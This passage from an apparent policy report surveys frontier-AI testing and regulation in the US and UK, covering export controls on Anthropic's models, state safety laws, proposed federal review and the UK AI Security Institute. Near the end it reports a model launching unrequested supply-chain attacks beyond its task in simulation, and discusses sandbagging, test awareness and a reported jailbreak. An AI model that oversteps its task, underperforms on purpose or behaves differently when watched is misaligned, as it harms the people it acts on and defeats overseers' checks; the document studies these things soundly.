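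She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organization does. The order sets no criteria, so a bank or hospital can't work out whether it qualifies, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring their friends.

The proposal for outside assessors would probably improve the technical quality of the tests. It would do less for their independence, because the department that the NSA belongs to would appoint the assessors and often provide much of their funding. The assessors would therefore find it harder to challenge a decision that the department's leaders wanted than to find a faulty task. The extra step would also take up part of a 30-day window, although Liu considers this manageable.

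There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself secret. Published tasks could end up in training data or reveal the NSA's own hacking methods, and a developer that knew the exact threshold could keep its model just below it.

These arguments cover less than the government has actually withheld. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. She points out that export-control rules have for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes that officials publish:

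- the kinds of capability that trigger a review
- a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power
- the criteria for choosing trusted partners
- yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended

De Mooy also wants developers to get written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. None of this would expose any hacking tasks. An annual count of reviews could reveal something if only three companies took part, but that seems a small risk to take to learn whether the system is in use at all.

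### The export-control order against Anthropic

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, in the second week of June. Fable 5 had extra safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to a limited group of users.

On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company that it now needs an export licence for a particular transaction. Under the letter, Anthropic needed a licence to export either model or give any foreign person access to it. This applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality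 at short notice, so it disabled both models worldwide.

Anthropic's latest models had already been out for several days when the government intervened, and American customers lost access too, although a Bloomberg story carried by Business Standard later described the government as blocking Anthropic from releasing them to foreign nationals. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the episode the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

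The government acted after another company reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. CNN identified that company as Amazon, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complained that it had received only "verbal evidence of a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", which it did not think justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people, LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reported. The restriction was therefore based on a suspected safeguard failure that a private company found after launch. The NSA's benchmark, which is meant to measure capability before launch, was not due for another seven weeks. Other agencies did not review the decision, and Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee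 in July that they did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The letter cited two legal provisions. The first, from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, from the export regulations, allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. This second provision is an odd basis for the rule, which also covered Canadians and Britons.

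A more basic question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the United States can legally be an export, but only if it is a "release" of that technology. According to the article, people who question Fable 5 receive answers but never see the weights or source code. It adds that the regulations exclude comparable cloud services and that a theoretical chance of obtaining the technology does not count as release.

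The rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a compiled program as an export, even though people can reconstruct source code from it. That weakens one reply Commerce could make, that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Mayer Brown adds that Commerce had concluded in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power.

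Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's authority. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, allowing "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and Anthropic's foreign staff to work with it. Fable 5 remained restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

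In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on standards for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to the letter cited in Frenkel and Swanson's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s most powerful AI models*. Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Neither side explained what technical changes, if any, had settled the matter. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. That wording suggests preclearance, which the order had disclaimed four weeks earlier.

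### How much choice developers have

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. When it announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, it limited the first release to a small group of partners at the government's request and gave officials the partners' names. The company said this "should not become the long-term default". According to De Mooy, the restricted phase lasted two weeks. In early August, after it had ended, she counted roughly 100 organizations with approved access to frontier models. In September, the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AISI before American officials had reviewed them.

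Developers can choose whether to give the government access to their model, but they have no say in whether it gets labeled. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, points out in Breaking Defense (2026) that the NSA applies the label using a benchmark that developers can't see or contest. The agency only has to share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might never learn that its model qualified for the label.

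The Anthropic episode does not prove that the government punishes companies for refusing tests. The framework did not exist in June, and Anthropic said it had worked with the government on safety beforehand. Two days before the letter, it had called for the government to have the power to block models with unacceptable risks. But the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over military uses of its models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners to punish companies in conflict with the administration.

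The testing is voluntary in that the order sets no penalty for declining. But developers know that Commerce has already stopped one launch with a letter, on uncertain legal grounds, and has kept the option of doing so again. Taking part does not protect a company from this, because the order does not guarantee that a model can go on sale after the review.

### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

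On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

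The accord covers Nvidia and Meta, which the August framework largely misses because both publish open-weight models. But auditors normally check whether a company follows its own procedures. They could find that a developer had skipped a safety test it had promised to run, yet the government would not learn from the audit how well the model can hack.

Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). A "czar" in Washington coordinates policy on one subject across departments, usually with more access to the president than legal power. Clayton already coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, in his current job. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director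 still makes the decision on covered frontier models.

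## US state laws and the proposals in Congress for compulsory testing

Federal agencies test American models only when the developers agree, but California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that puts binding duties on those developers. None of these laws requires a developer to give its model to the government, but the American AI Security Act, which two members of the House of Representatives introduced on 10 November 2026, would.

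### Three duties that are easy to confuse

- **Publishing a safety framework.** The developer writes down how it will look for severe risks and what it will do about them, and puts the document on its website. It runs the tests and judges the results itself.
- **Undergoing an audit.** An outside organization checks whether the developer has done what the law and its own framework require. The auditor doesn't have to test the model.
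- **Handing over the model.** A government body gets access to the model and runs its own tests.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test every new model on 200 questions about pathogens and to hold back any model that gets more than 80% right. Outsiders can read that promise because the company must publish the framework. An auditor could discover that the company skipped the test or launched a model that scored 85%. But only a tester with access to the model could probably discover that the 200 questions missed the model's most dangerous skills.

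The state laws compare as follows:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Undergo an independent audit | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |
| Hand the model to the government | No | No | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
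| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Which developers have to comply

All three laws use the same thresholds for training compute and company revenue. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and whose gross revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

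The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training that scores a model's attempts). If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 puts the model over the threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update these definitions, but it can't change them itself, so they may still fall behind the technology.

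Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each release, such as its intended uses, report critical safety incidents, and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. However, the main civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers.

### What developers must assess and publish

The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model doing one of three things:

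- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

This leaves out most societal risks. A chatbot that made a million people slightly lonelier over a year would not cause a "single incident".

A large developer has to explain in its framework how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses models against them, applies safeguards and uses outside evaluators. The framework also has to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, so the duty starts before public release. But none of the laws prescribes a test or sets a capability threshold. A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

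The laws make the framework binding, because the state attorney general can seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own rules. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that pledges ten weeks of testing for every model takes on more legal risk than one that pledges to test "as appropriate". Developers can also revise their frameworks. They have 30 days to publish a material change and a justification under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the codified version of SB 53's main duties. A company could apparently loosen a threshold on 1 June, launch a model on 10 June and disclose the change on 30 June.

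Before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these in a system card, the technical document that companies often release with a model, and may redact trade secrets and security details. None of the three laws prohibits a release because of a bad result, though the release could violate the developer's own framework.

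The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to MeriTalk SLG, but large developers don't need a framework under it until a year later. The delay matters little for companies that California already requires to have a framework.

### What developers must report to the state

Large developers must also send state officials summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency in Illinois. New York is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to receive them. The summaries are exempt from public-records requests, and none of the laws gives officials a right to check them by running the model.

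The definition of a "critical safety incident" is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a model's weights without creating a reportable incident, as long as nobody had yet been hurt, and a worrying score in a capability evaluation isn't an incident either.

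A developer that discovered an incident on 1 March would have until 4 March to report it in New York and Illinois, and until 16 March in California. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to the appropriate authority, such as the police.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the fine for not filing is $1,000 a day. Registration doesn't depend on a safety review, though it looks a little like a licence. New York's statements last up to two years and Illinois's up to one.

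The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading companies. New York may add to its requirements, because the new office can write further reporting and publication rules without new legislation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment containing these powers on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

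California and Illinois protect safety staff who report dangers or violations, but the RAISE Act does not. Both states require almost exactly the same anonymous internal reporting channel, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents Illinois's as an advance on California's SB 53.

### Audits in Illinois and verifiers in California

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 with the backing of AI companies, as Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026) reported.

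Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor needs access to people with expertise in frontier-model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor has to report on:

- whether the developer substantially complied with the law's framework and transparency duties
- any material departures from those duties, with the reasons and recommended improvements
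- how well the developer's internal controls work, including whether senior staff have enough authority

The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. But the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read the materials on site. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state. It keeps the unredacted version for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

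The audit is a real check on whether companies keep their promises, although each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. It mostly does not assess whether those promises are good enough, so an auditor could find that a company had perfectly followed a weak framework.

California took a voluntary approach in two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants will have to describe the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, so their work could involve more model testing than a compliance audit does. The organizations may charge the companies they assess market rates.

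Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit. The law offers an incentive to do so by making an audit carried out to a standard identified under it relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues a company over harm from an AI system. The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, argued that California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to, according to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

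CIO Dive reported that the companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Together, the two laws could give California credible auditors before it decides whether to make audits compulsory.

### How the American AI Security Act would work

AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) describes an earlier, now defunct bill for compulsory federal review. The bill would have set up a federal office to evaluate models for national-security risks and banned the deployment of risky ones. The American AI Security Act would give the work to the NSA instead. Its sponsors are Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican.

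The bill would direct the Commerce Department to write the detailed regulations, in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. According to MeriTalk, the process for a covered model would run like this:

1. Before releasing the model, the developer gives the NSA access to it, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The same applies before the developer deploys a substantially modified version.
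2. The NSA has 30 days to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The review can run for another 30 days.
3. The developer generally has to implement the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
4. If the government doesn't finish the required review in time, the developer may deploy anyway.

The review of a model handed over on 1 March would end by 31 March, or by 30 April with the extension. The launch could come later if the NSA asked for a change that took the developer several weeks to make.

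The bill goes well beyond Executive Order 14409, under which tests are voluntary and cover only hacking. It would make the NSA's advice almost as binding as a licence condition.

### The case for compulsory review and the objections

Gottheimer argues that the government needs to see powerful models before they reach users, and that voluntary testing can't replace national-security oversight. Private testers can help developers, he said on 17 November, but they lack the capacity and security clearances to do the government's job. His point about clearances is strong for weapons, because a private tester may not be allowed to know which details make an answer dangerous. CAISI's agreements allow developers to withhold their most worrying models, which a compulsory rule would also prevent.

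The government's own capacity to test models is less certain. The NSA knows a great deal about hacking, but it would probably need other agencies' help to assess weapons risks, and to get it within 30 days for every covered model and every substantial modification. If it fell behind, the missed-deadline clause would let developers release models without a completed review. The clause stops the government from blocking a launch by doing nothing, but it would also make the compulsory test a formality if the agency were understaffed.

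A separate draft bill would give CAISI $300 million over three years to evaluate frontier models, according to Gizmodo's *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward in Restricting State Regulation*. Spread evenly, that would be $100 million a year, about ten times the centre's present annual budget.

Delay would most affect developers that update their models often. Four substantial modifications a year would mean 120 days under review, or 240 if the NSA used every extension, though some of that time could overlap with the developer's own final checks. Much would depend on how the regulations defined "substantial". A narrow definition would mean fewer reviews but could exclude a model that had gained a dangerous ability from a modest amount of extra training.

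One objection is that testing would hurt innovation by making American companies wait while foreign rivals released their models. Gottheimer's separate bill would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private customers could still use them. A sixty-day wait is a serious handicap in this market, though it is also a short time to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

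A version of the bill that made access compulsory but did not let the NSA control the release of models seems easier to defend than the full bill. It would still let the government learn what the most capable models can do. If the NSA does get control over release, the case for a right of appeal is much stronger than under the voluntary scheme.

The bill went to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Intelligence. Congress has very little time to pass it before it lapses at the end of the current term on 3 January 2027. Gottheimer was already talking in November about what the next Congress might pass.

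### Federal attempts to override the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws judged to get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can lead to lawsuits, but it doesn't cancel state laws. Congress can do that by passing a federal law that displaces state laws on the same subject, which is called preemption.

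The most detailed plan for preemption is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists training requirements, evaluation standards and release conditions among the rules that states could no longer set. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

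The draft would leave in place generally applicable state laws and rules on what happens after deployment, such as those for companion chatbots. But DLA Piper concludes that it could displace all three state frontier laws. Developers would then be subject to one federal system of transparency and audits instead of several overlapping state ones. That would be a reasonable exchange if the federal duties were at least as strong and took effect immediately. If the state laws were displaced before the federal duties took effect, developers would have fewer binding duties than they do now.

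Obernolte and Trahan later introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would require large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The auditors would need a federal licence, according to the bill text published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act*. The bill would apply something like the Illinois model nationwide, whereas Gottheimer and Lawler want the government itself to examine AI models.

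The state laws already allow for a federal system. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own, but only if the federal law includes audits and incident reporting at least substantially equivalent to those in the state act. Neither the December order nor the June draft meets Illinois's condition or suspends any of the three state laws, so developers still have to prepare for New York's duties, which begin on 1 January 2027.

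## The UK AI Security Institute and testing without legal powers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though no law requires these companies to take part. Like CAISI, it relies on voluntary cooperation, but it is much better funded and publishes results on American models as well as Chinese ones. In autumn 2026 two parliamentary committees called for a new body with legal powers over frontier AI. Ministers have so far kept testing voluntary.

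### An institute that ministers can move

AISI has no founding statute, so the prime minister of the day decides where it sits in government. It spent its first years in the science and technology department, which Andy Burnham broke up when he became prime minister in July 2026. According to *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026), responsibility for AISI passes to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other ministries. The Cabinet Office also takes over AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector.

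The move brings the testers closer to the prime minister, who read parts of a letter from them to MPs in November. It also puts them in the department that wants officials to use more AI, which could make unfavourable findings about AI less welcome.

Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganize them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the decision "a big mistake". Losing staff would hurt AISI more than most public bodies, because the companies it tests compete for the same researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, gave evidence to MPs in October as co-founder of Resolution, according to the witness list for the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). One member of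 the House of Lords, quoted by Westminster Brief, claimed that AISI had more researchers "than anywhere else in the world". This is plausible only if AISI is compared with other government testers.

The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts AISI's budget at around $80 million (£60 million) a year. On 24 October the government announced another £120 million for the institute, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That would double the annual budget if spread over two years, or raise it by half if spread over four.

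The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab's job is to use AI to detect and track biological threats, so it doesn't replace AISI's work on whether models could help someone create one.

### Models by agreement

The companies at Bletchley accepted that governments should have a role in testing models before release. But in May 2024 a Commons committee found that the institute had been unable to access some developers' models before launch, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. The committee called on the next government to name any developers that had refused access, as Wired-Gov's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence* also reported. Naming a company publicly is about the strongest penalty a voluntary scheme can offer, and it only works if the government is willing to antagonise a company whose next model it wants to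 test.

Access seems to have improved after that. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister responsible for AI said that the institute had tested more than 30 models since November 2023, some before release and some after (Narayan, 2025). The figure shows that cooperation is common, but we can't tell how complete the coverage is without a count of the models AISI asked for and did not get.

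The arrangement also depends on the US government. In September 2026, after the White House asked that American officials see new models first, Anthropic confirmed that nobody outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1. In a published response, AISI cited its "long-standing arrangements" with developers, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*. By 12 October, Narayan had announced that AISI was again testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

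Developers have reasons to cooperate, since they get expert attention to their models' weak points and a launch looks more responsible if a government has tested the model first. But a company that expects a bad result a week before launch has the most to lose from sharing its model, and that is also when testing matters most. AISI, like CAISI, can test open-weight models without the developer's cooperation by downloading them once they are released.

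### From hacking to persuasion

AISI's five subjects, from cyber security to human influence, differ a good deal in how directly anyone can test them.

Cyber capabilities are the easiest to test, because testers can let a model attack a copy of a company network and see whether it gets in without harming anyone. They can't let a model help make a real chemical or biological weapon, so they test it on safer parts of the problem, such as planning an experiment or working out why a harmless laboratory procedure failed. A model could do well on every part and still be little use to a novice with no laboratory skills.

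Tests of autonomy check whether a model can carry out long tasks without help, and whether it can do things that would make it hard to control, such as copying itself to another computer. A good result on a safeguard test can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak.

Human influence covers persuasion and the ways people may come to rely on chatbots. To test for it, testers need volunteers as well as a model. Societal effects, such as job losses or a gradual loss of trust in the news, are even harder to measure by testing a single model.

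### Ten attempts at a simulated network attack

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose success at finding software flaws had alarmed American officials. The test used "The Last Ones", the 32-step, roughly 20-hour network attack on which AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3.

A task this long tests whether a model can sustain an attack over many connected steps, which separate hacking puzzles can't test. An intruder typically has to explore the network, steal a password, use it to reach another machine and then start again from there. A model that is very good at finding flaws will still get stuck if it loses track of which passwords it has already tried.

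The evaluation went roughly like this:

1. Anthropic gave AISI access to the model by agreement.
2. The testers placed the model in the simulated network with the goal of taking it over.
3. They let it make ten separate attempts.
4. They recorded how far each attempt got and whether it reached the end.

Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of the ten attempts.

This is strong evidence that the model can sometimes carry out a long network attack by itself. It is much weaker evidence of how often. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. An attacker may not care much about the difference. With a 30% chance each time, five independent attempts would give

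1 − 0.7^5 = 0.83

or an 83% chance of at least one success. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, though, because a company that noticed the first would probably change its passwords before the second.

Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result can't show that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-protected bank. The 20-hour figure is how long the task would take a person. It doesn't measure how long the model took or show whether it could do other 20-hour jobs.

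In May AISI repeated the exercise with a newer version of Mythos Preview and with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Repeating it so soon made sense, because small improvements in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard. A model that finished 30% of the time would be getting each step right about 96% of the time:

0.963^32 ≈ 0.30

If its success rate on each step rose to 98%, it would finish about 52% of the time. A modest update could therefore take the model from finishing occasionally to finishing more than half the time, so a score for "Mythos Preview" applies only to the version that AISI had in April.

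### Unrequested attacks, donations and downloadable models

AISI's September results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concerned what the model does without being asked. The testers used a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. Supply-chain attacks tamper with software that the victim already trusts, for example by hiding malicious code in an update.

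All of this happened in simulation, so nobody was harmed. In this set-up, the newer model went beyond its instructions between four and five times as often as the older one. The 29% attack rate doesn't apply to Astra's ordinary jobs, because most offer no opportunity for an attack and the public version has filters that the tested one lacked. But the result should worry a developer that runs the model internally with fewer restrictions, in conditions closer to the test.

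AISI studied persuasion with researchers at Oxford. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donations are more convincing evidence than survey answers, because people can say they have changed their minds without giving anything up.

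The result suggests that a fraudster or a campaign could get expert-level persuasion cheaply and use it on many people at once, which seems worrying. It is far from showing that chatbots could swing an election, because voters also hear from friends, newspapers and rival campaigns, and may close the window when a chatbot starts talking about politics.

AISI has also studied how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones, because the lag is roughly how long governments have to prepare before anyone can download a model with a given ability. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap at about four to eight months. In the joint test, which is more recent, Kimi K3 carried out a complete attack in one of ten attempts, three months after Mythos Preview had carried out three.

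One success against three is too small a difference to show which model is better. Average progress is more informative because failed attempts count towards it too. On that measure, Kimi K3 was more than 11 steps behind the best American models. Its developers had come much closer to a model that occasionally completes an attack, but not to one that does so reliably. The lag may also be different in biology than in hacking, since developers may have removed some of the relevant biology material from the training data.

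### Why a low score is weak evidence of safety

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, by improving its instructions, giving it better tools or letting it try for longer. Testers never find the best possible method, so a capability score is a lower bound:

best result with the methods tried ≤ best result with any method

A model that fails to break into a server when it has only a text prompt may succeed if someone adds a program that keeps notes and suggests a new approach whenever the model gets stuck. A test score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, which makes a high score more informative than a low one. But the bound applies only to the test environment, so a score could understate what the model can do in a simulation and still overstate what it would do to a real company.

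AISI deals with weak elicitation by removing obstacles, as when it tested Astra without its cyber filters, and by allowing several attempts at each task. It also repeats the same exercise when a new version of a model comes out. These measures tighten the lower bound on a model's capabilities, but a criminal group with six months to experiment could still find something the institute missed.

Test awareness is a harder problem, because even a carefully run evaluation is hard to interpret if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Astra might have attacked more freely if it realized the companies were simulated, or less freely if it expected someone to read the logs.

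AISI has studied the risk that a model deliberately performs below its ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform and another team tried to identify them, but could not do so reliably. Training a model on a single correct demonstration of the task brought out the hidden ability. But it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming on purpose, so a jump in score doesn't prove that a model was.

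The training method also gives testers a practical reason to want grey-box access, since they can't fine-tune a model without it.

Testing time is also limited, and was less than a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ready-made test environments help testers work faster. AISI and CAISI, for example, published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after the model's release. AISI also continues testing after release, so it can follow up on questions it had no time to settle before. This works reasonably well for a closed model, because the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the product.

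More money would pay for more staff and more computing power, which lets testers run many attempts at once, but it wouldn't let them force a developer to hand over a model three weeks earlier.

### Ten gaps and a separate regulator

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discussed that weakness in *Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), their report on AI safety and security, published on 18 November 2026. They called AISI's work "invaluable" but stressed that AISI is not a regulator. They argued that voluntary cooperation can't guarantee that AISI sees a model before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

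The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards:

1. The government has not defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No statute gives the authorities power to demand access to a model.
3. Developers' safety claims don't need independent verification.
4. Controls on training, internal deployment and containment are too weak.
5. Developers don't have to produce safety evidence for outside scrutiny before release.
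6. They have no general duty to report AI incidents and near misses.
7. No authority has adequate powers to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for models whose release nobody can reverse.
9. The rules on liability and redress are inadequate.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The committee had heard from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as from former employees of AI companies. Developers told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But according to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the companies use different safety thresholds and each judges whether its own models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet.

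The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers of designated high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change to a model's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment.

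Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable and answer to Parliament for it, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. There are good reasons to separate AISI's job from the regulator's. Researchers who test models may not be the best people to run a legal case, and a scientific institute can admit uncertainty more freely if its reports are not also rulings. The separation would do less to keep developers candid, since they would know that AISI's findings could reach the regulator and lead to a ban.

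Some of AISI's conduct also strengthens the case for a clearer legal footing. The chair of the Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that a request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed until September (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away. De Zoete gave evidence on 13 October, but a statute could set out when the institute must report to Parliament and what it must publish.

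The biggest difficulty with the proposal, as the committee recognizes, is jurisdiction. American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, largely outside the reach of British law. A regulator in London could stop a company from selling a model in Britain, but would find it much harder to pause a training run in California. An attack on a British hospital can still come from a model that nobody sells in Britain. A demanding test might also lead companies to launch later in Britain than elsewhere.

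A narrower law would avoid some of these problems. Parliament could give AISI the right to test any frontier model before its UK release, and leave the decision on release to the developer or to ministers. Companies that already cooperate would lose little, and a company that refused testing would lose its British customers until it agreed. This right to test seems the strongest part of the committee's case. The committee's proposed powers to halt training would need cooperation from the US government, which looks unlikely at present.

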